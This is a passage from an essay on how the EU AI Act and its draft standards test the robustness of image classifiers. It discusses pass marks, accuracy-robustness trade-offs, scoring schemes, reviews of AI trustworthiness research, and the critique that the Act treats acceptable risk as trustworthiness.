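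4. **The pass mark.** This is the largest acceptable fall in performance or the largest acceptable share of failures.
5. **The size of the test.** With few images, a good result may be luck.
6. **The time between repeat tests.** The draft calls for regular checks after release, and more frequent ones where the risk is higher.

The draft contains no values for any of these. Developers must fix the pass mark before the assessment and justify it by the task, the context and existing good practice. If they did not set it at the start of the project, they can set it during development, after measuring the network's ordinary performance. A company that already suspects its network loses three percentage points in fog could therefore set the maximum permitted loss at four.

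Choosing what to measure matters as much as choosing the numbers. Tamponi and colleagues separate "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay the same, from "robustness to what", the change it should withstand. In their examples, a filter that selects videos for children should avoid letting harmful ones through, even if it blocks some harmless ones, and a shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves.

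The two invented classifiers from the discussion of harm show how this choice can reverse a result. After a perturbation of 1,000 street images, A confuses cars with vans in 50 and B no longer detects the pedestrian in five. Suppose 100 of the images show a pedestrian and the largest acceptable fall is two percentage points. If the developers measure overall accuracy, A's score falls by five points and it fails, while B's falls by half a point and it passes. If they measure the share of pedestrians detected, A's score is unchanged and it passes, while B's falls by five points and it fails. Either test would comply with the draft if the developers justified their choice.

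The draft allows developers to measure adversarial robustness with the fast gradient sign method instead of stronger attacks, although this method can make a network look much more robust than it is. The draft also states that statistical methods, unlike formal ones, offer no guarantee.

Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for particular fields, such as medical imaging, and a shared collection of tests that companies could extend. Field-specific standards could set some of the numbers, such as the range of scanners and radiation doses that a classifier must handle, which would leave companies less room to choose an easy test. But written standards go out of date, and a company could train its network to pass a known test without making it more robust to anything else. Updating the shared collection would reduce both problems, but it would need continued funding.

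### When the properties conflict

A list of properties is hardest to apply when improving one makes another worse. In the 2025 tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, adversarial training raised a network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 46.34% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 94.85% to 83.83%.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of both accuracy and robustness but does not specify how much of one to give up for the other. Its phrase "as resilient as possible" would be a poor guide if taken literally. Even under small random noise, it would favour the adversarially trained network, whose correct labels change less often, although the ordinary network labels more images correctly.

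Combining the properties into one score does not resolve the conflict. Suppose an auditor takes a weighted average of accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack:

- If robustness to attack counts for 10%, the ordinary network wins by 85.4 to 80.1.
- If it counts for 50%, the adversarially trained network wins by 65.1 to 47.4.

The ranking changes at a weight of about 19%. A buyer who sees only the final score cannot tell that the auditor's choice of weight decided the result. The right weight depends on how likely an attack is where the buyer will use the classifier.

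Setting a minimum for each property prevents a strength in one from hiding a weakness in another. But if a buyer required at least 90% accuracy and at least 40% accuracy under attack, neither network would qualify. The buyer would have to lower one of the minimums, look for a better network or do without one.

Papademas and colleagues try to make scores less subjective by using PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by their links, and a variant called TrustRank. They represent the expert group's requirements and their components as points in a network and calculate how trust spreads between them. The calculation is repeatable, which helps when two assessors would otherwise give different marks. But someone still has to decide which points to connect, and TrustRank also needs a set of points that count as trusted from the start. These choices still give some requirements more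 weight than others, in a form that is harder for a buyer to read than explicit weights.

Whether a classifier counts as trustworthy also depends on which list is used. Papademas and colleagues compared ten reviews of AI ethics guidelines, each covering between 6 and 200 documents. The reviews identified between three and ten main principles. Three reviews included neither safety nor the avoidance of harm among these principles, and none named robustness. A classifier could therefore score well on some of these lists without anyone testing how it behaves when its input changes.

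### What researchers mean by trustworthiness

Academic work on AI ethics also emphasises some properties far more than others. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on the ethics, fairness and accountability of AI. The researchers found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness". After removing six extended abstracts, they screened the other 235 and analysed the 43 that made a real contribution to the subject.

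They sorted the papers' definitions into seven themes:

1. transparency as a foundation of trustworthiness
2. benchmarks, audits and compliance
3. people's tendency to see AI systems as human-like
4. ethics, including fairness and respect for what users intend
5. effects on society, regulation and accountability for harm
6. justified reliance on a system's reliability and technical robustness
7. established models of trust, together with the NIST and ISO definitions

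Mehrotra and colleagues see a fundamental tension between the first theme and the sixth. The question is whether a system is trustworthy because people can see how it works or because it has proved reliable, even if nobody can see inside it. Rudin and the defenders of opaque medical tools disagree over the same question.

The review's sorting of papers into themes is rough in places. It puts a paper that draws on computational reliabilism under transparency, although Durán and Formanek developed that theory to justify relying on computations that nobody can follow. The sixth theme rests on only three papers, and the first on ten. The tension is real, but counting papers at these conferences is a poor way to judge which side has the better argument.

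Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Robustness appeared in four, and safety and reliability in three each. The choice of conferences probably explains much of this pattern, because researchers who verify neural networks mostly publish elsewhere and often write "robustness" where others would write "trustworthiness". Even when the two groups use the same word, they may test different properties.

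The review also found that 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly verify or validate their account of trustworthiness. Of the nine that did, five used surveys, which measure trust rather than trustworthiness. The ISO/IEC definition requires that someone be able to verify the result, and most of these papers do not include that step.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the AI Act makes a similar substitution. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, an article from 2023 about the Commission's original proposal, they accuse the EU of treating acceptable risk as if it were trustworthiness. In outline, their argument is:

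1. The EU presents the Act as a way to make AI trustworthy and so to increase people's trust in it.
2. For a high-risk system, what the Act actually requires is that the remaining risk be acceptable.
3. Acceptability is a yes-or-no judgement that experts and companies make, mostly before a product goes on sale.
4. Trust varies by degree and from person to person. It grows or shrinks with experience, and it depends on the institutions behind a system as well as on the system itself.
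5. A judgement that the risk is acceptable therefore doesn't establish that people will trust the system or have good reason to.

The final text of the Act still has the feature they criticise. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't define "acceptable". People affected by a system may also reasonably disagree with the judgement. For example, a bank may accept a classifier that wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants, but most of the harm falls on the applicants it rejects.

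The legislator's approach has much in its favor, because an authority has to decide yes or no on whether a company may sell a product, even if trust is a matter of degree. Guide 51 uses tolerable risk in the same way for ordinary products, and few people would want toy safety to depend on how much parents trust the manufacturer. A law can also require evidence that might justify people's trust, even though it cannot require them to trust a product.

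Besides the judgement before sale, the Act requires companies to monitor their systems in use, and Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. The Act places these duties on companies, which people can hold responsible. That partly answers the philosophers who object to calling software trustworthy. Article 15 does not use the word "trustworthy", so a court could apply it without deciding what the word means.

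The criticism is stronger when it concerns who makes the judgement. In the aviation model that Huang and colleagues took as their starting point, an authority examines the manufacturer's evidence. The Omnibus's preamble indicates that, among the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. A company that sells a credit classifier can itself choose the metric, the perturbations and the pass mark, run the test, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. An authority can investigate later, after applicants have already received their credit decisions.
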